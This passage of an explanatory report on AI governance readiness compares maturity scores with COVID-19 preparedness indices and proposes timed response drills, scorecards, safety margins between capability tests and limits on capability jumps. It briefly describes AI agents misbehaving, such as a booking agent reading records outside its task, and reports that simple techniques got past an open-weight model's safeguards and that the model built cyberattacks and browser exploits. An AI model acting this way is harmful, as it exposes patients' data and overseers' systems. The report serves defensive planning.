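This result is more favourable to the index, but national income per person predicted excess deaths just as well. A score that becomes a good guide only after more than a year is also of little use in a sudden jump, because an organisation is most exposed in the first weeks, before its safeguards have caught up. Some of the early pattern was probably luck, though, since the virus didn't reach every country at the same time.

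### The 2023 reanalysis

The most thorough defence of the index is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They studied 183 countries over 2020 and 2021 and tried to correct for both age and poor record-keeping. Instead of reported COVID-19 deaths, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. They then compared each country with the United States:

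**mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the US rate**

Suppose a country would have had 20,000 excess deaths if its excess death rate at each age had matched the US rate. If it actually had 30,000, its ratio is 1.5.

Countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths per person before the age adjustment (correlation +0.11, which could easily be chance) and clearly lower mortality ratios after it (−0.39). The next table gives the results after also adjusting for national income.

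| Score | Change in mortality ratio for each 5 extra points | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
| Risk environment | −0.30 | −0.46 to −0.15 |
| Response | −0.19 | −0.36 to −0.01 |
| International norms | −0.17 | −0.33 to −0.01 |
| Prevention | −0.11 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Health system | −0.10 | −0.23 to 0.02 |
| Detection | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.00 |
| Whole index, using WHO's estimates of deaths | +0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
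| Whole index, using *The Economist*'s estimates | +0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

The effect in the first row is large. A 20-point gap between two countries would correspond to a difference of about 0.84 in their ratios, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly the same results.

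The last two rows show the main weakness, which is that the favourable result depends on estimates from one research group, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. For countries that score below 40, its estimates of excess deaths are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries have no reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gap with statistical models. If a model assumes that more people die where health systems are weak, it will partly create the link the researchers then find. Ledesma and colleagues plausibly argue that the other two groups rely too heavily on reported deaths. Only a higher score for risk environment was associated with lower mortality in all three sets of estimates.

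Some of the detailed results also give little support for recommending drills. The index's separate indicators for practising response plans and for running emergency operations had no clear link with mortality. Either these activities helped less than expected, or public documents are a poor way to find out how well a country does them.

The United States was the most striking exception, ranking first on the index but 41st out of 57 high-income countries on mortality. Across all income groups, 62 countries had lower mortality ratios, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*. Iceland had one of the lowest ratios despite a 2019 score of only 46.3.

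Some of the researchers had a stake in the index. Three of the eight worked at NTI, which co-produces it, and two at the Gates Foundation, which had helped to pay for it. The researchers declared no competing interests. In their favour, they published unfavourable results as well as favourable ones.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, using estimates from the same institute. It looked separately at how many people in 177 countries caught the virus and how many of those died, adjusting for age, income and factors such as altitude and average body weight. Neither the index nor the JEE had a meaningful link with either outcome. Whether preparedness scores appear to predict performance therefore depends on which deaths researchers count and which other differences between countries they adjust for.

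Preparedness probably helped somewhat on average. But even the favourable correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries, before any adjustment for income. A government could have predicted very little about its own outcome from its score alone.

### Familiar diseases and a new one

A capability jump confronts an organisation with something its assessors had not seen, so it matters whether scores predict performance less well for new threats than for familiar ones. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested this in 91 countries in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*. After adjustment for age, wealth and access to health care, each extra percentage point on the Joint External Evaluation was associated with about 3% fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019. For COVID-19, higher scores were associated with more deaths three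 months into the pandemic, and there was no significant association at six or twelve months.

Lee and colleagues similarly found that countries on higher levels had fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia, but no lower COVID-19 fatality rates. This evidence is weaker because the labels in the published data seem to be mixed up. The average "fatality rate" is listed as over 16,000.

Jain and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Doctors already know how to test for and treat common infections, and laboratories have the supplies. The JEE assesses whether a country has a testing system, but not how far or how fast the country could expand it. By April 2020, the United States had carried out almost 4 million COVID-19 tests, while Nigeria, with nearly two-thirds as many people, had carried out fewer than 7,000. Outbreak specialists have since tried to address the lack of a speed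 measure by setting targets in days.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of a maturity ladder under a sudden shock, and the ladder predicted performance poorly. The result also fits what Harter and colleagues found in software, where maturity reduced severe defects during development only when the requirements were clear. A health department at a high stage of AI governance may well have fewer ordinary incidents, such as an employee pasting patient records into a chatbot. But it should not assume that its score also shows it is ready for an ability that no AI model had when it was assessed.

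### What the scores are for

In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue that all these tests are misguided because preparedness scores exist to help countries find gaps and direct money to them. A country needs laboratories and trained staff to handle a pandemic, but it can have both and still fail. They also object to summing up a pandemic in one number, such as total deaths by a given date, which ignores the social and economic damage and combines phases that called for different policies.

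They accept that prediction is a fair test where causes and effects are stable, as when testing whether hospitals that follow infection-control rules have fewer deaths after surgery. In complex, changing situations, they think researchers learn more by studying in detail how particular responses worked.

The US results show how the index can help in this way. GHS Index's *United States of America* (2021) gives the country 100 for infection control and for its capacity to test and approve new treatments, but only 33.5 for access to health care, against a world average of 55.2. Anyone who read past the overall score could see this weakness. The overall score hides it because high scores elsewhere offset it, as they did for weak containment in the health department's average of 3.5.

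This defence is a good one, but if a high score was never meant to predict a good outcome, a board cannot cite it as evidence that the organisation is ready. A low score is still useful, because missing something necessary is a reason to expect trouble. But somebody has to establish that a practice is necessary, and without checking against outcomes, that again depends on the opinion of experienced people, which was Bach's complaint about the software ladder in 1994.

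### Capacity that went unused

The United States did have much of the capacity reflected in its score. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023), in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, describe a huge network of high-quality laboratories that the government was slow to use for testing, so the virus spread unnoticed in the first weeks. The government had no national database of school closures while officials argued about whether they reduced infections. The country also scored well for training epidemiologists, but political interference kept the national public health agency from applying their science, according to Baum and colleagues.

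They describe this as a gap between having a capacity and being willing to use it. They think the index also overlooked political leadership, community organisations and social security. Sick pay, for example, makes it easier for people to stay at home when they are infectious.

Trust seems to matter too. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government and one another. They estimate that if people everywhere had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, there might have been 40% fewer infections worldwide. The equivalent figure for trust in government is 13%. Both estimates are valid only if trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries cannot establish. The index did include public confidence in government, but only as part of the risk environment, one of six categories, and averaging the categories reduced its effect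 on the overall score.

Much of this also applies to AI governance. A health department may have a written shutdown procedure and a named person with the authority to use it. In a crisis, that person would have to cancel hundreds of appointments because an AI agent might be misbehaving, perhaps with the director on the phone asking for another hour. An assessor can record that the procedure exists, but it is much harder to record whether anyone will use it under such pressure. IBM's managers bypassed their own processes under pressure from a customer, and Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause when it expected competitors to continue.

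Trust within an organization also affects how it responds to problems with AI agents. Staff who expect blame will be slow to report an agent's odd behavior. If they think the governance team bans tools for no good reason, they may keep using a tool after being ordered to stop.

Scale is easier to check. A department that has practised switching off one agent can find out whether it could switch off forty on the same afternoon.

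### How far the comparison holds

COVID-19 was in one respect an easy test of preparedness scores, because pandemics are a known kind of threat. The 2019 index report had specifically warned of a fast-spreading respiratory disease, and the index's designers could draw on a century of experience with influenza and on recent outbreaks of SARS and Ebola. People who design AI maturity models have to guess what future AI systems will be able to do, so their scores could easily be worse at predicting performance in a crisis.

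In other respects, an organisation has the advantage over a country. A prepared health department can disconnect its own AI agent in minutes, whereas controlling a virus takes the cooperation of millions of people. The department cannot, however, disconnect a model that criminals are using. Health departments within one country are also far more alike than Iceland and India, so their scores should be easier to compare.

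Countries differ in ways that have no equivalent in an organisation, such as the age of the population. Many of the disagreements between researchers are about how to adjust for these differences, which has no bearing on AI. COVID-19 was also a single event, and a different disease, such as one that mainly killed children or spread through water, might have produced a different ranking.

The comparison therefore can't show how well AI governance scores would work, but it does put the burden of proof on people who sell or rely on them. The health indices had expert panels, public methods and data on almost every country, yet it is still unclear whether they predicted anything that national income did not.

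### Digital and AI maturity scores

There is less direct evidence on organisations. *A decade of digital maturity models* (Thordsen and Bick, 2023) reviewed 64 works on models that rate a company's progress in using digital technology. A typical model has six dimensions and four to six stages, and many take their structure from the software ladder by Paulk and colleagues. People widely assume that a higher stage means better business results, but critics in the literature say there is a lack of data to support this. There are also no objective criteria for comparing models. Eleven of the 64 works came from industry associations and consultancies, which often have a model to promote.

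Software development has better evidence, but it concerns the quality of planned work, not performance in an emergency. The evidence is weaker for AI governance. Sadiq and colleagues found no study that had even applied an existing AI maturity model, and Acharya's incident figures come from simulation.

A simple comparison of AI governance scores with real incidents could easily make the most mature organisations look the worst, because organisations with good monitoring find more of their own incidents and those with honest managers report more of them. Early COVID-19 researchers faced the same problem, and health researchers got around it by counting all deaths, whatever the recorded cause. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to plant the same test incident in every organisation, such as an agent that starts reading files it doesn't need, and record how long each organisation takes to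 notice and stop it.

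## Measuring readiness by response time

Planting the same test incident in several organisations would show how long each takes to respond, instead of giving it a maturity grade. A manager can compare that response time with how long the organisation has before somebody can misuse a new AI ability against it.

Warning time runs from the first credible sign that a model has a dangerous ability until the people who would misuse it can get hold of it. Subtracting it from response time, which is how long a safeguard takes to put in place, gives the exposure window:

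**exposure window = response time − warning time, or zero if warning time is longer**

### A twelve-month gap

Suppose a developer announces that its newest model can break into ordinary office networks, and gives it only to selected partners. Six months later, another company releases an open-weight model with the same ability. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, so criminals now have the ability too. The warning time was the six months between the announcement and the open-weight release.

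One health department needs a way to isolate infected machines quickly, which its maturity ladder puts at the next stage. Reaching that stage takes 18 months and the department has six months of warning, so it is exposed for 12 months. A second department has already decided which machines it would disconnect, and has a signed contract and an approved budget for the work. It needs only two months, so it is ready before the warning period ends. If the first model with the ability had been open-weight, neither department would have had any warning.

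| Warning time | Exposure with an 18-month climb | Exposure with a 5-month project | Exposure with a 2-month prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first release is open) | 18 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 15 months | 2 months | None |
| 6 months | 12 months | None | None |
| 9 months | 9 months | None | None |

The second department did the slow work, such as procurement and legal approval, before the warning came. Response time leaves that preparation out, so a two-month response may have taken a year or more to set up.

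Eighteen months is optimistic by the standards of software firms. *Moving On Up* (Hayes and Zubrow, Software Engineering Institute, 1995) reported that organisations typically took 30 months to get from level 1 to level 2 of the Capability Maturity Model, and 25 months from level 2 to level 3. A Hewlett-Packard division whose manager had promised level 3 in 36 months calculated that it could complete level 2 in under 12, with fewer than three full-time people. "CMMI Level 2 Within Six Months? No Way!", a 2007 article in the defence software journal CrossTalk, had a title that played on readers' doubts that level 2 could be reached that quickly.

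Even a 12-month climb would leave the first department exposed for six months. Six months would be fast enough, but few of the hospitals that Prakash and colleagues simulated climbed that quickly. The department would probably do better to build the one safeguard it needs and leave the rest of the stage for later.

### How much warning organisations get

The example resembles what happened after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners in April 2026. About four months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

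They published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and "similar" does not mean equal. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a test of building attacks, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78%. But for a health department with ordinary defences, it matters little which of the two models is used to attack it.

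A department's warning time also depended on which sign it acted on. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies believe it is no longer possible to restrict these abilities to well-meaning users. A department that started preparing in late June had about two months before GLM-5.3 came out, half as long as one that started in April.

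Researchers estimate the usual delay by measuring how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of model ability to do this. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights were released, and that figure is more useful for planning because the warning period ended then. After release, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

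Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also measures general ability and gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar figure from the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, on which GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* relies on the institute's own tests of an earlier model, GLM-5.2. The essay *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot access.

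| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, on the day the weights came out | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 175 days (Amazon Ergo, the best US model) |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months (public); 8–10 months (private) |

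Six months is therefore a reasonable assumption for cyberattacks, though the actual lag may be shorter. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of a closed model only four months older. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap was about three months in October 2025 and has since risen.

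The private benchmarks suggest a longer delay, and they may measure real ability better, since developers can tune their models to public tests. As with forecasts, a planner should still allow for the early end of the range. The choice of estimate matters most to an organisation that needs between two and ten months to respond, and hardly at all to a department that needs 18 months, which is exposed under every estimate.

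These lags are also closer to the maximum time available to respond than to the average, because a criminal who tricks a closed model into helping, or steals one, does not have to wait for an open-weight model. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders cannot use the months when only the developer knows to prepare. Prompt disclosure, which some incident reporting laws now require, would give them some of that time.

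Some warnings leave only hours to respond. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code is often public before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the public fixes for six Firefox versions and up to 48 hours for each. It built a working attack on all six, the fastest in 12 hours, for about $1,000 of computing per version. The attacks could read files on a user's computer once the user opened a web page.

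Firefox updates come out weekly. If a fix becomes public six days before the next update and an attack takes two days to build, users are exposed for four days, and longer if their employer delays updates. However, Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including setting up the experiment, and a similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Even so, taking a month to install browser updates is a problem that a quarterly review will not fix.

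### Four clocks

An organisation can measure its response time by running a realistic exercise and timing each step separately. The next table covers an exercise in which an assessor arranges for one of the health department's booking agents to start reading records it doesn't need. The clocks start when a member of staff reports the agent's behaviour.

| Step | The clock stops when | Invented result |
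|---|---|---|
| Find | Staff have a confirmed list of every service that uses the same model | 5 hours |
| Decide | Somebody with the authority gives the order | 26 hours |
| Restrict or switch off | No affected agent can reach the records | 1 hour |
| Restore | Patients can book again, by a safe route | 40 hours |

The department took 32 hours to make the records safe, and 26 of those hours, more than 80%, were spent waiting for a decision. A better switch-off tool would have saved an hour at most. An assessor who checked only for an inventory, a responsible manager and a shutdown procedure would have found all three but missed the delay.

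The time taken to restore service does not count towards the exposure window, because the records are already safe by then. It should still be measured, since a manager who expects to lose bookings for a week will hesitate to give the order. The time taken to notice the problem should be measured too. If nobody had reported the agent for three weeks, that delay would have mattered far more than the 32 hours.

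The steps are the same for a threat from outside, but the work differs. Staff have to find the machines the new attack could reach, decide which can go offline, then patch or disconnect them. This can take months, particularly if they have to replace old equipment.

### The 7-1-7 target

Public health already has a response-time measure. Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target in *The Lancet* in 2021, after COVID-19 had exposed the weakness of preparedness scores. A country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its start, then notify the public health authorities and begin investigating within one day. Within seven more days, it should complete a set of early response steps, including confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting treatment and control measures.

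Bochner and colleagues tested the target on 41 past outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, and published the results in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2023. The countries met the detection target in 54% of events, the notification target in 71%, the response target in 49%, and all three in only 27%. A country can therefore do fairly well at each step and still fail most of the time, because the outbreak keeps spreading during whichever step is slow.

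For each event, officials also recorded what had held them up. These records make the target more useful than a score because they identify problems a ministry can fix, such as a laboratory that takes ten days to confirm a result. The study did not test whether faster responses meant fewer deaths. Officials also had to reconstruct the dates afterwards, and the first day of an outbreak is often a guess. Tests of AI systems can avoid this dating problem, because an assessor who plants a test incident knows exactly when it began.

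### What bank stress tests add

The 7-1-7 target measures responses to events that have already happened. An organisation preparing for a jump in AI capability also needs to know how it would cope with something worse. Bank regulators have long tested banks for this.

In early 2009, during the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest American banking groups against a deeper recession than most forecasters expected. They estimated that the 19 could lose about $600 billion over two years, and that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion more capital to stay sound. The regulators published each bank's result and gave those ten banks six months to raise the money, with the Treasury ready to supply it if investors would not. Nine of the ten raised enough by the deadline.

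Someone other than the bank chose the scenario, and failing had a consequence. A stage score usually has neither feature. For AI, an assessor could assume that every attacker will gain the latest restricted model's abilities tomorrow. The department would then have to show how long it would take to protect patient records with its present staff and systems. If that is too long, the department would get a deadline and a budget.

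However, a stress test can mislead if its scenario is too mild or tests for the wrong threat. US unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the 8.9% that regulators had assumed for that year in their harsher scenario. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed a European test of its capital, but by October it needed a government rescue because it could no longer borrow the short-term money it depended on. A department could likewise pass a test based on data theft and then fail when an agent floods its phone lines. Assessors should therefore change the scenario every time and include some that nobody has seen yet.

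### Rewriting the scorecard

An organisation that already uses a five-level ladder can adapt it. The health department's rewritten scorecard keeps the six areas from the earlier example but replaces each level with an exercise result, a minimum and an expiry date. The figures are illustrative, and a hospital with agents that adjust medication would need much stricter ones.

| Area | Old level | What the exercise measures | Minimum | The result expires |
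|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 4 | Time to list every service that uses a named model | 4 hours | After 3 months, or when a supplier changes a model |
| Accountability | 4 | Time to reach someone who may switch an agent off | 15 minutes, day or night | After 3 months, or when that person leaves |
| Staff training | 4 | Share of staff on shift who can take bookings without the agent | 80% | After 6 months |
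| Supplier checks | 4 | Time for the supplier to explain what it changed | 1 day | When the contract or the model changes |
| Monitoring | 4 | Time to notice a planted fault | 1 hour | After 3 months, or when an agent gets new tools |
| Containment | 1 | Time to cut off every affected agent | 10 minutes | After 3 months, or when an agent gets new tools |

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that a military AI system that was ready when it entered service can become "un-ready" later, for instance after retraining. An organisation's readiness score can go out of date in the same way, so it needs an expiry date. Three months is a sensible limit if open-weight models follow closed ones by about four months. An expiry date is not enough by itself, because a later version of the same model can be much stronger, as AISI found with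 Mythos Preview. Results should also lapse after outside events such as the release of an open-weight model that can carry out an attack the last exercise left out. The box for an expired result should be blank, because a board that sees last year's score of 4 will tend to assume that it still holds.

Browne and Bailey require a system to meet a minimum standard on each of their five criteria, including governance and the readiness of the people who will use it, before full deployment. The department's scorecard would likewise set a consequence in advance for failing any minimum. That consequence need not always be a ban. A department that can't cut off its agents in ten minutes could still let them draft letters, but not change records.

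In an unannounced exercise, the assessor picks the day and hour, including nights and holidays, and tells only the few people needed to keep patients safe. One good result proves little, since a department that meets its target only 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing four exercises in a row (0.7⁴). The board should see every result, including the slowest, and count real incidents as well as drills.

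The department authorises decisions in advance by writing down a trigger, an action and the person who may take it. For example, if an agent opens records outside its task, the manager on duty switches it off without asking anyone, and the director reviews the decision the next day. If the manager gives the order within 15 minutes, the department's response time falls from 32 hours to a little over six. Legara and colleagues list a defined authority to approve, limit or refuse a deployment among the signs of readiness, and the same person could also have the power to withdraw it. The authorisation should also protect managers who switch off an agent that turns out to be harmless. Otherwise they will call the director first, which will bring back the 26-hour delay.

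### Staged drills, gamed clocks and missing staff

Organisations can rig exercises. A director who knows the date will put the best people on shift, and an assessor who depends on the director for next year's contract may choose an easy scenario. Unannounced exercises and outside assessors help, though they cost money and annoy people. Drills may also not be enough, given the weak COVID-19 results for practising response plans.

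Staff can also game the response times. They can delay the official report until they have nearly solved the problem, which makes the response look quick. A planted fault prevents this, because the assessor knows when it started. Staff can also meet a ten-minute target by switching off everything at the first odd result, but cancelled appointments can hurt patients too. The scorecard therefore needs to include false alarms and the time to restore service, because a department that shuts down quickly but does so needlessly three times a month is not well prepared.

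The lack of staff is harder to solve. A clinic with four employees can't keep someone on call every night or run a surprise exercise each quarter. But it has fewer systems to find and fewer people to consult, so its whole procedure may be one phone number and a paper appointment book. Neighbouring clinics could share an on-call service, or a supplier could agree by contract to cut off an agent within a set time, if somebody tests that promise. If none of this is possible, the clinic should not give its agents powers that it cannot withdraw quickly. This protects the clinic from its own agents, but it depends on suppliers and government agencies for protection against outside attackers, even if its scorecard is good.

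Defenders of maturity ladders can still rightly object that a fast response depends on basics such as an inventory. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) describes the evidence as quite extensive and concludes that it supports assessment as a tool for improvement. Goldenson worked at the institute that created the best-known ladder, but the conclusion agrees with later results from Harter and colleagues.

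The same review describes an earlier maturity model, which Richard Nolan derived in the 1970s from the computing budgets of three firms. When other researchers tested it, they found that the various signs of maturity did not reliably rise together, or even always move in the same direction. A department can therefore keep the practices in its own model without following their fixed order, and choose which to learn next by looking at which response time was longest in the last exercise.

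## Rules for developers and regulators that allow for sudden jumps

A clinic with four employees can't do much about a dangerous model that anyone can download. The clinic depends on what the developer did before releasing the model and what a regulator required. Developers and regulators can allow for sudden jumps without predicting them by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, letting defenders use it first, or keeping the steps between models small.

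### Safety margins between tests

Developers test their models at intervals, and a model can improve a good deal from one test to the next, so safeguards have to start early. The safety margin is the gap between the level of ability that triggers a safeguard and the level at which the safeguard becomes necessary. If ability grows at a steady rate, the smallest margin that works is:

**margin = 2^((months between tests + months of jump) ÷ doubling time in months)**

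AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If developers test every six months and there is no jump, the margin has to be a factor of 2.4, because task length grows by that much between tests. Suppose a safeguard against hacking becomes necessary once a model can complete eight-hour tasks. The developer would then trigger it at 3.3 hours, because a model just short of that at one test could reach eight hours by the next.

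If the pace of progress doubles, task length grows 5.9 times between tests. A model just short of 3.3 hours at one test would reach 19 hours by the next, and it would spend the last three of those six months above the eight-hour level without the safeguard. A doubling is plausible. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration of April 2024 at 90%, and METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled again by October 2026.

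| Months between tests | Margin on the old trend | Margin if the pace doubles | Margin on the old trend with a seven-month jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

More frequent testing works well against a faster trend but much less well against a sudden jump. If the pace of progress doubles, a developer that tests every three months instead of every six needs no more margin than before. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills, and a jump of that size calls for a margin of 3.3 even with monthly tests.

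These figures assume that the safeguard is ready to switch on. If it takes three months to build, the developer must add those months to the interval, which raises the margin for six-monthly tests on the old trend from 2.4 to 3.8. The margin must also cover whatever the tests miss. When Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing in 2024, it found that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low, but an attacker would use both techniques.

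Each doubling of the margin allows for a jump 4.7 months larger, but it also starts the safeguard 4.7 months sooner. If no jump comes, users spend those months under restrictions that are not yet needed. A developer can reduce this burden by responding in stages. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder measures before its threshold for automated research. In the hacking example, a developer might start building the safeguard and switch to monthly tests at 1.4 hours, then apply the safeguard at 3.3 hours.

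### What should prompt a new test

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. It also required a test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold step so that a model could not exceed the buffer between tests.

Anthropic later gave an example that can be used to check this design against faster progress. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year.

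| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| A sixfold buffer lasts | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A fourfold compute trigger prompts a test every | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Growth between six-monthly tests | 3 times | 9 times |

The six-month interval that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 fits within the buffer at the slower rate but not at the faster one. A compute trigger works better because it brings the tests forward when the developer speeds up. But someone has to estimate how much the algorithms have improved, and that estimate may be poor just when the improvement is unusual.

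Measured capability is another possible trigger. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities. This kind of trigger responds to a jump from any cause, including better tools around an old model. But "clearly" needs a numerical definition. Anthropic's capability index had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so a trigger of 3.4 points would prompt a test about every three months. Many of those tests would come at the wrong time, because 3.4 points is smaller than the uncertainty around a single score.

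A developer could sensibly use all three triggers and test as soon as any one of them is met. The main drawback is the amount of skilled staff time this takes, and Anthropic's experience with its three-month deadline suggests that tests are worse when hurried. It would probably be a better use of the same staff to run low-effort automated tests every month and a full round whenever those show an unexpected gain.

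### Restricted first release

A margin does not help with an ability that nobody set a threshold for, such as Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, in which selected partners used the model to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* reports that there were about fifty partners, all vetted.

As a general rule, if a developer's tests show that a model has a dangerous ability that existing defences can't handle, the developer would give the model to defenders first, and to everyone else after a set period or once the important repairs are done. This restriction can protect against a sudden jump for about as long as competitors need to catch up, which seems to be four to seven months for cyber skills. A longer restriction would gain little, since the first developer can't control the others.

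A rule's trigger has to be a test of the dangerous ability itself. Mythos Preview scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, but according to Mentat all frontier models scored between 91% and 95%. Under a rule based on that benchmark, Mythos Preview would have counted as an ordinary release.

Defenders outside the programme benefited too. When a partner repairs a browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including a health department with no access to the model. But the department has to install the update before attackers can learn from it, so a programme that produces hundreds of repairs also creates a lot of urgent work for organisations that had no say in it.

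One objection is that a private company made all the decisions. Anthropic judged how dangerous the model was, chose who could use it and decided how long the restriction would last, and nobody outside had a right of appeal. Under its October 2024 plans, it would exempt some customers from its safeguards based on their trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. These criteria are reasonable, but a company that applies them alone will often be judging its own customers and competitors. Outsiders also couldn't try the model to check the company's claims about it.

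Access was also unequal. A large software company in the programme could search all of its own code, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used component could do so only if Anthropic chose that project. Partners may also have gained a commercial advantage, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses is usually good at other programming tasks.

A regulator could partly answer these objections by publishing the criteria, reserving places for public services and volunteer projects, and setting a date for review. It would have to choose the defenders in advance, because if a committee took three months to approve them after the model was ready, only one month of a four-month lead would be left. A programme with thousands of members would be fairer than one with fifty, but each extra member would increase the risk that somebody steals or misuses access.

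### Limits on the size of each step

Restricted release starts after a developer has built the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argued for acting earlier and slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. OpenAI then proposed a way to do this. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), recommended a common measure of progress. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out the principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

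Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits on how capable their models may become relative to people. A developer that reached a limit would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

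OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next:

**log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the piece that came next)**

**perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)**

A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. At 25%, the perplexity would be 4. A lower perplexity is better. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss that Du and colleagues used to locate the start of some abilities.

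overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A limit at 0.70 would therefore give developers a place to stop and look before they entered that range.

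The measure does not saturate the way exams do, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks the measure is much better than counting compute, because much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently.

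However, equal changes in perplexity may not mean equal changes in danger. In the same collection of reactions, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Mowshowitz also warns that scores vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into pieces, so companies would need to use the same test if they were held to the same limit.

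### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it makes a poor limit by itself.

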